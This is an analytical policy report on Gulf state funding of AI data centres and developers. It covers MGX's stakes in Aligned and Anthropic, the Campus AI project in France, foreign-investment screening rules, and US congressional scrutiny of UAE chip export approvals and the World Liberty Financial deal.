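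Press reports differ about who was in charge. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes a group led by GIP, with MGX investing alongside it. The Information's source expected MGX to be the largest shareholder. Both could be right if GIP manages the investment and MGX put in the most money. MGX probably shares control if it can veto Aligned's budget or the dismissal of its chief executive, but probably not if it has only standard minority protections. Yahia is also AIP's vice-chairman, but the title alone doesn't show whether he can block a decision.

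Kuwait has an interest too. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) list the Kuwait Investment Authority among AIP's main financial backers, and Milbank advised the authority's infrastructure arm, Wren House, on the purchase (Milbank, 2026). Kuwait's stake and rights aren't public either.

If no foreign investor gained control, CFIUS could normally review MGX's stake only if Aligned were a TID business, meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Based on public information, it probably isn't. Its main American sites, such as Dallas, Chicago and Phoenix, are far from undersea cables. Its patents cover cooling systems, and the contents of a patent aren't secret. According to Yahia, large cloud companies provide more than 80% of its business. Those companies can encrypt their customers' data. But one unusual site, or a contract that gave Aligned access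 to readable personal data, could make it a TID business.

In that case the compulsory-filing rule for state-backed investors wouldn't apply either, even if MGX has more than 25% of Aligned's votes.

The buyers probably filed voluntarily, to get the protection of a clearance. Kirkland & Ellis wrote in October 2025 that the deal needed regulatory approvals and should close by the end of June 2026. It closed three weeks late, which could reflect a long review or something unrelated. Aligned didn't mention CFIUS when it announced the completion. If CFIUS cleared the purchase, congressional leaders received a certified document about it, but the public can't confirm that.

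### Could CFIUS review a minority stake in a listed developer?

Anthropic, in which MGX has a stake, is probably a TID business because of the personal data it holds, but a stake of 1% or 2% with ordinary voting rights isn't enough for a review.

CFIUS's power to review MGX's investment in Anthropic depends on what other rights, if any, MGX has. Investors in private companies often negotiate access to internal information, and some get a board observer. Either right could allow a review, although access to information would probably matter only if Anthropic's models count as critical technology. Investors usually lose these rights when a company lists, but CFIUS could still review an earlier purchase that qualified when it closed. MGX's agreements from the private funding rounds aren't public.

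Shares that MGX bought in the listing, on the same terms as everyone else, are very unlikely to qualify for CFIUS review, in which case Congress would receive no notice. The same would be true of shares bought on the Nasdaq next year.

Stock-market rules could eventually reveal more than the foreign-investment rules do. Large fund managers that do business in the United States generally must publish their American shareholdings every quarter, so MGX may have to disclose its Anthropic shares by mid-February 2027. An investor must also report within days or weeks when it passes 5% of a listed class of voting shares. For Anthropic's Class A shares, 5% was worth about $60 billion at the first day's close, so a Gulf fund could buy a stake larger than MGX's entire first fund before that rule applied.

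### The war with Iran

Iran's attacks damaged some AI projects in the Gulf, but most construction continued. In July 2026 satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of Bloomberg's reporting. In Abu Dhabi, state-backed companies took steps to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building the 5-gigawatt campus. Khazna still expected to open the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of the year.

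The war didn't stop Emirati money from reaching the United States. After the first strikes in February, MGX joined funding rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic, closed its fund above target, completed the purchase of Aligned and bought more Anthropic shares. But MGX had agreed to buy Aligned four months before the war, and some of the fund's investors may also have decided to join before it began.

The war's effect on Gulf governments' finances is harder to determine, because fighting in the Gulf can raise the price of oil while making it more difficult to export, and the sovereign funds don't regularly publish what their governments give them. Humain planned in September to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. It wants to build more than 6 gigawatts, which would cost about $300 billion at $50 billion a gigawatt. Humain would need outside money for that even in peacetime,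 so the fundraising is weak evidence of financial strain.

The greater risk may be that foreign partners lose interest. Jacopo Piccelli of the advisory firm FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that local investors remained committed but international ones were divided. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become expensive buildings with no servers. If foreign companies invested less in Abu Dhabi, the matching investment the UAE owes in the United States could also shrink.

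### Influence or only returns

MGX has very large unrealized gains on its Anthropic shares. The shares have given it little formal power, since the founders and the trust control the company.

Gulf investors have more say over data centres. Aligned's owners can influence where it builds and which customers it serves, although Aligned depends so heavily on a few cloud companies that it can't easily ignore them. Aligned has kept its management, and the buyers promised it operational independence. MGX also gained formal power at TikTok's American business in January 2026, with 15% of the new company and one of its seven board seats.

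Investors can have informal influence over a company that hopes to raise more money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in a July 2025 staff memo, which Wired obtained, that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company. He wrote that Anthropic should refuse if they asked for concessions. Such requests will be easier to refuse now. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and then raised another $107 billion from the listing and a private share sale. OpenAI's operating losses are still growing, so it may be in a weaker position.

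No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed what an American developer builds or whom it serves. The UAE has had more visible success with the American government, which has granted chip licences.

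## Gulf-financed compute in France and other allied countries

The French and UAE governments agreed on a data centre in France before any company announced one. On 6 February 2025, the week before a Paris summit on AI, President Emmanuel Macron and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, watched the signing of a framework for cooperation on AI. Middle East AI News' *France, UAE deal to build 1 Gigawatt AI data centre* names the signatories as the French foreign and economy ministers and, for the UAE, MGX's vice-chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak.

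The UAE-France framework for cooperation in artificial intelligence is mostly general, but it includes a specific plan for a 1-gigawatt campus in France. Akin Gump's *UAE and French signed UAE-France Framework for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists investment, advanced chips, data centres and training among the framework's subjects. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) reports the French presidency's announcement that the UAE would pay for the campus, at an estimated cost of €30 billion to €50 billion.

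In May 2025, École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) announced a company, now called Campus AI, to build an AI campus near Paris. Bpifrance is France's public investment bank, and Mistral is the country's best-known AI developer. The partners chose Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of the capital, and raised the planned capacity to 1.4 gigawatts. In June 2026 they announced a second site and a goal of up to 3 gigawatts across France, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

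The published costs are hard to reconcile. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, calls Fouju a €50 billion project. But Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026), the government's press kit for an investment summit that month, puts the second site at about €7.5 billion. Gulf Today reports that this site doubles the initial investment by the venture and its partners. If so, they had planned to put only about €7.5 billion into Fouju, or 15% of the €50 billion.

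The most likely explanation is that the €50 billion includes chips and servers that customers will buy. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a fully equipped 1.4-gigawatt campus would cost $70 billion, or about €60 billion. If customers are buying the equipment, much of the February 2025 investment described as Emirati may come from non-Emirati companies.

### Who owns Campus AI and who will use it

The partners have not published their shareholders' agreement. Petitjean, who writes for a French site that monitors large companies, worked out the shares from partly redacted company filings:

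| Shareholder | Share of Campus AI |
|---|---|
| MGX | 70% |
| Bpifrance | 25% |
| Nvidia | 4% |
| Mistral | 1% |

*MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project* (Petitjean, 2026) is openly hostile to the venture, but the filings are good evidence for these figures. MGX executive Thibaud Desfossés runs the company.

A quarter of the shares may not give the French state a veto. In a standard French public company, a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block a change to the company's articles. Bpifrance may have negotiated stronger rights, but the agreement that would show this is confidential. According to people who described the public consultations in Fouju to Petitjean, the developers refused to say what powers the state had to keep the project "sovereign", calling the information a trade secret.

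MGX's 70% stake in the venture also does not mean it owns 70% of the computing power. According to the venture's own description in Eiffage's *Campus AI enters the implementation phase* (2026), it buys land, builds the electrical and shared infrastructure, and invests alongside data-centre developers. Those developers could own a large part of each building, and their customers could own the chips inside.

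The intended customers are major cloud and AI companies. Mistral will get access to capacity "at scale", but the partners haven't said how much, at what price, or whether Mistral has priority if capacity runs short. They also haven't publicly ruled out American customers, and the largest cloud companies, which are the obvious tenants for a campus of this size, are American.

### What exists so far

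Very little of the campus existed by the middle of 2026. The government's press kit described Fouju as under construction, but AFP still called it a planned facility four days later. Campus AI had just hired the French builder Eiffage to build a substation and shared works for more than €120 million, about 0.2% of the €50 billion. Eiffage described the contract as the start of the operational phase.

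How quickly the campus can expand depends on its electricity supply. RTE (2026), the public company that runs the French transmission grid, agreed in January to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. There is no published date for the full 1,400 megawatts. The backers expect to finish the first phase in 2028, so the campus does not yet provide any computing power.

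Mistral already has some computing capacity of its own, separate from Campus AI. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first site runs 18,000 advanced chip systems and that Mistral plans 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by 2027. That is a seventh of the capacity the partners plan at Fouju.

### What parliament decided and what the executive decided

The French parliament has voted on general rules for data centres. Ministers and public companies made the decisions about this one.

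The French government probably did not need parliament's approval to conclude the framework with the UAE. Article 53 of the constitution requires approval for some international agreements, including trade treaties and those that commit the state's finances. Akin Gump's summary of the framework describes intentions to cooperate, which would not normally require approval, although the full text could contain firmer commitments.

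The state invests through Bpifrance, a bank Parliament created in 2012. Parliament doesn't vote on the bank's individual investments, and the size of this one isn't public. If the shareholders paid the full €7.5 billion for Fouju themselves, in proportion to their shares and without borrowing, Bpifrance would contribute about €1.9 billion. The real sum is probably much lower, because data-centre developers and lenders will pay part of the cost.

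The state's other main contribution is a faster grid connection, which may be worth more to the developers than Bpifrance's money. RTE designed a "fast track" for very large electricity users, and the energy regulator approved it in spring 2025. The government then asked RTE to apply it to five sites, including Fouju. A state task force also helps developers find land.

France's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) passed the lower house on 14 April 2026 and the Senate a day later. The bill changes planning law by letting the government designate large data centres by decree as "projects of major national interest". The state can then change local planning documents to fit a designated project, speed up its grid connection and, with the local authority's agreement, issue the building permit.

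Some members had wanted to abolish this type of designation. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 30 avril 2025* (2025) records a debate on an amendment to do so, which the bill's rapporteur and the industry minister both opposed. The Constitutional Council later struck down 23 of the law's 84 articles entirely and two in part, according to CNGTC, the national council of commercial court clerks, but left the provision on data centres in place.

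According to the French ecology ministry's *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026*, authorities can still refuse a permit where water is short, and designation doesn't give a data centre the "overriding public interest" status that developers need before they can harm protected species. The press kit for investors had suggested that designation would make that exemption secure, but the ministry's account is safer to rely on because it describes the law as enacted.

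The Fouju site didn't depend on this vote, because RTE signed its grid contract four months before the law took effect. The second site could benefit from the law, but parliament would still have approved only a procedure for data centres in general, and the government would choose which projects received it.

A bill to regulate where companies build data centres reached committee in the French Senate in February 2026. In its report, the committee concluded that existing rules already met most of the bill's aims and that finishing the planning law was more important. The committee adopted no text of its own, which left the full Senate to debate the original version.

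Local politicians have more direct influence than national ones, and a strong financial reason to agree to the campus. Fouju's annual budget is €650,000, and its mayor expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year. Opponents point to the campus's 613 backup generators, and about 100 people held a protest picnic in May. The regional environment authority called the project's scale "extraordinary". The local procedures are not designed to decide whether an Emirati fund should control the site.

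### Foreign-investment screening in France, Britain and the EU

France's foreign-investment screening rules probably didn't apply to MGX's investment in Campus AI. The economy minister must approve an investment when a non-EU buyer takes control of a French business in a sensitive field, or passes 25% of its votes (10% if it is listed). Petitjean found that Campus AI began as a shell company in April 2025 and that MGX was its only shareholder by June, six months before the other shareholders joined. A shell company has no sensitive business to protect, but the rules could still apply if Campus AI later bought a company that hosted sensitive data, or if MGX sold its shares to another foreign investor.

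| | Does it cover a new data centre? | Are the rules stricter for state investors? | What is parliament told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Generally not | No lower threshold, but the minister can consider links to a foreign government | Senior members of the economic and finance committees get an annual report and can examine the government's handling of past cases |
| United Kingdom | Not the construction itself, but ministers can review the purchase of land and other assets | No | An annual report with statistics, and a public notice of each order that blocks a deal or sets conditions |
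| European Union | Its definition of investment is broad, but only national governments can block a project | No, but state control or funding is a listed risk factor | The European Parliament gets a public annual report |

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers the widest powers of the three. Investors must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company that does certain work in any of 17 sectors, which include AI and data infrastructure. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that bring material influence, and purchases of land, equipment or intellectual property, if they suspect a security risk. They could therefore review a purchase by MGX of undeveloped land in England for a data centre, whereas CFIUS could normally review a similar purchase in the United States only if the land was near a sensitive site.

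The act applies to both British and foreign buyers and has no separate test for sovereign funds, but in practice ministers do consider state ownership. In January 2024 they set conditions on the relationship between Vodafone, the British telecoms company, and e&, an Emirati state company that held 14.6% of Vodafone. Vodafone had to set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work.

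The government had to publish a notice of that order, with the companies' names and a summary of the reasons. The British public learns more about deals that worry ministers, although the US Congress gets more documents about deals that CFIUS clears. Parliament has no vote on a case and no right to advance notice. In 2021 the House of Lords tried to require confidential reports to Parliament's intelligence committee, but the government persuaded the House of Commons to reject the change.

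The EU's 2019 investment-screening regulation mainly requires governments to share information. A country screening an investment must tell the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can give an opinion. The country doing the screening makes the final decision. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement that will require every member state to screen investments in certain sensitive fields, including some AI technologies, but will let each country decide whether to screen new construction. Member states have 18 months after the new rules enter into force to apply them, so the 2019 regulation still governed deals in late 2026.

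Another EU law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, is tougher on state investors. It lets the Commission examine whether a foreign government's support gives a buyer an unfair advantage. In 2024 the Commission made e& accept conditions before buying most of a central European telecoms group, because e& had an unlimited guarantee from the UAE. But the law protects competition, not security, and companies have to notify a takeover or joint venture only if the business has EU sales of at least €500 million, which excludes a campus that hasn't opened and has no sales.

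New data centres therefore largely escape screening in Europe too. The gap matters less in France than it might elsewhere, because Campus AI needed the state's grid company and wanted the state's investment bank as a partner. Officials could have set conditions for either. But a minister who has promoted a project at two summits may not negotiate hard, and any conditions officials did set aren't public.

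### More independence, or a different dependence

Supporters argue that the campus will give Europe computing power that American companies don't own. Mistral could rent far more capacity than it could afford to build, and French suppliers of batteries and electrical equipment would gain orders. Desfossés proposed his own test in Gulf Today: "every gigawatt should compound value in France, not simply flow through it".

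The buildings will also be under French law. An Emirati owner can't move a substation out of the country, and in a crisis the French government would have far more power over a data centre in Fouju than over one in Virginia. This is a good argument for building data centres in France, regardless of who finances them.

Petitjean objects that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund with close ties to American technology companies and the Trump administration, controls a project that France calls sovereign. MGX owns shares in several of Mistral's American competitors. As the project's majority owner, it could probably favour other customers over Mistral or decide not to expand, unless the shareholders' agreement prevents this. The chips will probably come from Nvidia, so the campus would still depend on an American supplier and American export policy.

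France is also drawing investment from outside the Gulf. At the June 2026 summit, Japan's SoftBank promised up to €75 billion for 5 gigawatts of capacity, and Canada's Brookfield raised its planned investment to €30 billion. Among smaller Emirati projects, Phoenix Group plans an 18-megawatt campus near Lyon, and Petitjean reports that G42 is working with the American chip company AMD on sites around Grenoble that could reach 1 gigawatt. Because there would be several foreign owners, no single government could withhold most of the country's capacity, but most of these projects, like Campus AI, are still plans.

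Mistral also funds compute by selling capacity before building it, which doesn't give customers control of the site. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large European organisations agreed in August 2026 to buy several years of this capacity. They include the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts.

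European ownership of computing infrastructure doesn't stop American companies from using it. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mistral wants France to reserve its nuclear power for European firms. Yet in the same month, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (La Clé Publique, 2026). The contracts that set who can use a data centre, and who has priority when it is full, may matter more to European independence than the nationality of its shareholders. For Campus AI, those contracts are either secret or not yet signed.

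## What members of Congress have tried, 2025 to 2026

Members of the US Congress spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to find out why the UAE was getting so many American chips, and whether a private deal with the president's family had anything to do with it. Most of them were Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers and could do little more than ask questions. A bipartisan group also wrote bills that would notify Congress of some chip exports or let it block them. But the group was concerned about China, and the most prominent of the bills would not cover sales to the Gulf.

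### The World Liberty Financial deal

Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024. Their co-founders were Steve Witkoff, whom Trump soon chose as his Middle East envoy, and two of Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, a company called Aryam Investment 1 reportedly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later and reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, had backed it.

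House Oversight Democrats (2026) published a letter to the Commerce Department's inspector general that sets out the reported terms. About $187 million of the first $250 million payment went to Trump family companies, and $31 million went to companies linked to Witkoff. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel took two of World Liberty's five board seats.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, a World Liberty token designed to be worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The issuer of such a token can earn interest on the dollars that back it. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

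The chip approvals came after both deals. They began with the framework later in May and continued with the authorisation of 35,000 chips for G42 in November and G42's licence-free status in July 2026.

### What the evidence supports

World Liberty doesn't deny selling the stake. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*, its spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link to the chip decisions "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had a role in the deal. Trump has said he didn't know about the deal when it was signed, according to The Defiant. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said the president has no involvement in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties. A person close to Witkoff told reporters that Witkoff received briefings on the G42 negotiations as envoy but took no part in them.

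Trump's own financial disclosure gives some support to the reported sums. It shows that unnamed "Third Parties" own part of World Liberty, according to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures*. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, puts his income from the deal at $263 million in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). The House letter reports that Trump personally owns 70% of one of the two family companies that received the money. Suppose that nearly all of it went through that company, and that the buyers later paid the other $250 million on the same terms. His share would then be:

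($187 million + $187 million) × 70% = about $262 million

The close match suggests that the sums in press reports were roughly right and that the buyers have paid in full, though it could be a coincidence. Nobody has published the contract, so the evidence for Sheikh Tahnoon's part in the purchase still comes mainly from the Journal's reporting.

There is much less evidence that the deal influenced chip policy. Warren's staff report of June 2026 lists ten official actions after the sale that benefited the UAE. Some plainly helped Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. In March 2025, for example, CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras, an American competitor of Nvidia, after a review that had reportedly delayed Cerebras's plans to go public. Others were more general, such as the decision to drop a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to many countries.

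Both documents overstate some points. The staff report describes MGX as owned and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, although the Abu Dhabi government appears to own about half of MGX's management company. The House letter says Trump approved the export of 500,000 chips, but that number was only a reported yearly quota, and the November authorisation for G42 covered less than a tenth of it.

The timing is consistent with a corrupt bargain, but also with other explanations. When the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 chips for G42, it authorised the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain, which isn't known to own any of World Liberty. For the July 2026 rule, the department cited Emirati support for American security interests, including in the war with Iran. According to a letter from Warren on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, Politico reported that career staff had warned of major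 security risks before that rule and that the White House went ahead anyway. That would mean political officials overruled the staff, but it wouldn't establish why. The two sides could also have reached an understanding without anyone stating a condition, as with the Saudi payments to the Contras. Only internal records or sworn testimony are likely to settle whether there was a bargain.

### The letters and the replies

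Democrats asked for that kind of evidence many times and got very little. The Hill reported that in September 2025 Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked the inspectors general of the State and Commerce departments, and the government's ethics office, to investigate Witkoff and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The State Department's inspector general replied in December that the office was evaluating the request, according to Semafor. Middle East Eye said the reply appeared to be a standard response that did not commit to an investigation.

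On 11 February 2026, 15 House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to examine eight points, including whether the White House had made the licensing decisions and whether any officials had objected. Two days later, Warren and Senator Andy Kim sent the Treasury six questions about CFIUS and World Liberty, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They asked whether the parties had filed, whether CFIUS had fast-tracked the deal, and whether the Treasury secretary had discussed it with Trump, and requested answers by 5 March. No reply to either letter is public.

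A reply might not have helped much, judging by the Treasury's answer to a similar request. In December 2025 Warren asked CFIUS to examine Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds were helping to finance. A Treasury official replied 12 weeks later that CFIUS considers the security effects of any deal within its jurisdiction and takes appropriate action, but didn't say whether CFIUS would review this one (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

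World Liberty's investors may have had no duty to file with CFIUS, because the mandatory-filing rule for state-backed investors may not apply if Aryam belongs to Sheikh Tahnoon personally. CFIUS could quite possibly review the purchase anyway, since the company collects personal data and a 49% stake with two of five board seats could amount to control if it came with enough vetoes. CFIUS could still open a case now, but if it found a serious risk, it would refer the deal to the president, whose family owns part of the company.

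Warren also asked Jonathan Gould, the main federal bank regulator, for World Liberty's unredacted bank charter application, which might name the company's owners. Gould told her at a hearing that he would consider the request, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

Members came closest to a direct answer at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July 2026. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he or Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the Trump family. Kessler testified that he had not, but he didn't say whether Lutnick had. *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from Kamlager-Dove's office, includes the written questions that she and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, sent Lutnick on 19 August.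 Warren had sent him seven questions two weeks earlier. Lutnick's answers, if he gave any, aren't public.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Legislation had more support from Republicans. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the month the administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Mast argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) that Congress should review foreign sales of any technology that shifts military power, as it has done with arms sales since 1976.

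Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains how the House bill would work:

- Before licensing exports of chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days during the summer recess.
- Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the export.
- For more powerful chips, the department would have to refuse every licence, with no exceptions.

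These rules would apply only to "countries of concern", which the bill lists as China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The secretary of state could add others from export group D:5, the countries under American arms embargoes. The UAE and Saudi Arabia buy large amounts of American weapons and aren't in that group, so sales to G42 or Humain would need no notice to Congress. The bill might make some exports to the Gulf easier, because approved American cloud companies could skip certain licences for chips they own and control in countries outside the restricted list.

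Notice to Congress depends on a licence application, and G42 and the Emirati government no longer need licences for AI chips. To receive notice in their case, Congress would have to add the UAE to the list of countries and also restore the licence requirement.

The Senate version, by Republican Jim Banks and Warren, might do that for any country it covers, since it prohibits blanket approvals. But it seems to give Congress less power to delay or block a sale. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, mentions no waiting period or resolution to block a sale. Instead, the Commerce Department would certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on users or help unauthorised people gain remote access. As with CFIUS clearances, the officials who want to approve a deal would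 also write the certificate. The Senate version would keep the ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern in place for 18 months.

### Two other chip bills and the defence bill

The GAIN AI Act, also by Banks and Warren, would make chip companies give American buyers priority before exporting advanced chips to countries of concern. The Chip Security Act, by Warren and Republican Tom Cotton, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. In her statement, Warren names the UAE as an example of a country of concern when describing each bill.

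A location check would be useful in the UAE, where companies can lawfully buy chips and might then send them on to China. It wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting the same chips over the internet. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, covers such rentals, but it would require American cloud providers to check their customers, so G42 might fall outside it.

Supporters have tried to attach these bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill, because Congress passes one nearly every year and a president is reluctant to veto it over a single provision. But the negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions can drop provisions that one chamber has already passed. They dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam, even though the Senate had passed it in October 2025.

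| Bill | Does it cover the UAE? | Position in the defence bill for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No, judging by the House version | Banks secured a version in the Senate's bill in July 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Yes, according to Warren | No announced place; Banks presents AI OVERWATCH as building on it |
| Chip Security Act | Yes, according to Warren | Supporters asked congressional leaders in June to add it; inclusion unconfirmed |

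More than 20 national security experts, former officials and advocates signed a letter asking Congress to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). By 15 October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A month later, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) still urged Congress to protect the chip industry by passing the bill without such additions, which suggests the dispute wasn't over. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

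### Why blocking a sale usually takes two-thirds of both chambers

Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers, and the president can veto it. A president whose own officials have approved an export will nearly always veto a resolution to block it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

Democrats won the House and Senate in the November 2026 elections but remain far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. On election night they had 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). With those totals, they would need 70 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators to join them, though the final Democratic count may be higher.

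Many laws once let one or both chambers of Congress block an executive decision with a vote that the president couldn't veto, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1983. Congress then rewrote the arms-sales law to use joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale. Trump vetoed three in 2019, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. House Democrats introduced more in May 2025 against a $1.4 billion sale to the UAE, and these also failed.

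Members have more influence before the formal notice. The State Department usually shows committees a planned arms sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally waits while the two sides negotiate, so officials can change or abandon the sale without a public defeat. This is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored an objection to $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips under an administration that opposes the bill.

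A law requiring notice of Gulf chip sales would therefore rarely stop a sale, but members of Congress would learn of it in time to object.

### Spending limits, rule reviews and the texts of agreements

Congress can also act without passing a new export law. One way is a spending rider, a clause in an appropriation that forbids an agency to spend money on a stated purpose. G42's licence-free status ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a new notice, so a rider forbidding BIS to spend money on that notice would let the status expire. The president could stop the rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill. G42 could still apply for ordinary licences unless the rider covered those as well.

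The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by joint resolution, which the Senate minority can't filibuster but the president can veto. Congress normally has about 60 working days to act, but the period restarts in the new year for rules issued late in a session. Whether BIS's July rule qualifies depends on how many days each chamber sits before the end of 2026. There is no public sign that members have used a spending rider or the review act against the UAE rule.

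The Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of international agreements, which could at least give members more information. In their August letter, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick for the text of any agreement or memorandum with the UAE on export controls. Meeks is the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, one of the committees that should receive such texts. His request suggests that he hadn't seen everything, though he may have been checking for side agreements.

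The act also gives him a more direct route. It covers a non-binding document if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it, even when the department considers it unimportant. A letter to the commerce secretary probably doesn't have the same effect. The rule exempts some defence and intelligence arrangements, and officials might try to use that exemption for parts of a chip deal.

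### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will take control of both chambers, according to *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026), so every committee will get a Democratic chair. The party hasn't formally chosen them all, but the senior minority member usually becomes chair. That would put Warren in charge of Senate Banking, which oversees CFIUS and export controls, Meeks in charge of House Foreign Affairs, and Robert Garcia in charge of House Oversight, which can investigate almost any subject.

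Kamlager-Dove has made the most specific promise about chips. In February 2026 she announced that she would open an investigation into the UAE deal as chair of the House subcommittee responsible for export controls (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026). Warren wants Lutnick and Kessler to testify, and as chair she could schedule the hearing herself.

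On 18 November, Garcia wrote to Eric Trump, a World Liberty co-founder, telling him to preserve his records for investigations in the new Congress. The letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2026) covers World Liberty but doesn't mention the UAE or chips. Garcia sent similar requests to other members of the Trump family and senior officials, according to the Associated Press' *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (2026).

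Other plans are still vague. In a September Reuters report, relayed by Yemi in *Trump family business empire could face a major reckoning after election*, Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal named Trump-linked cryptocurrency companies as a subject of interest but said Democrats had not yet drawn up a list of targets. Political Wire's *Democrats Target Trump’s Crypto Businesses* (2026) quotes Politico's report that the ventures were under pressure from lawmakers and investors by the start of December.

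The main new power is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A committee can use one on World Liberty or its American directors without the administration's agreement. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress needs a legislative purpose to demand a president's personal papers, and that courts must check whether it needs them. Garcia's letter calls the inquiry "essential for legislative reform", perhaps with that test in mind. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but a lawsuit can take years.

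Gulf witnesses are even harder to reach. The Senate subcommittee that investigated PIF's golf investments issued subpoenas in 2023 but never got testimony from the fund's governor. Sheikh Tahnoon is a foreign official living abroad, so committees would have to rely on records held by American companies, banks and government departments.

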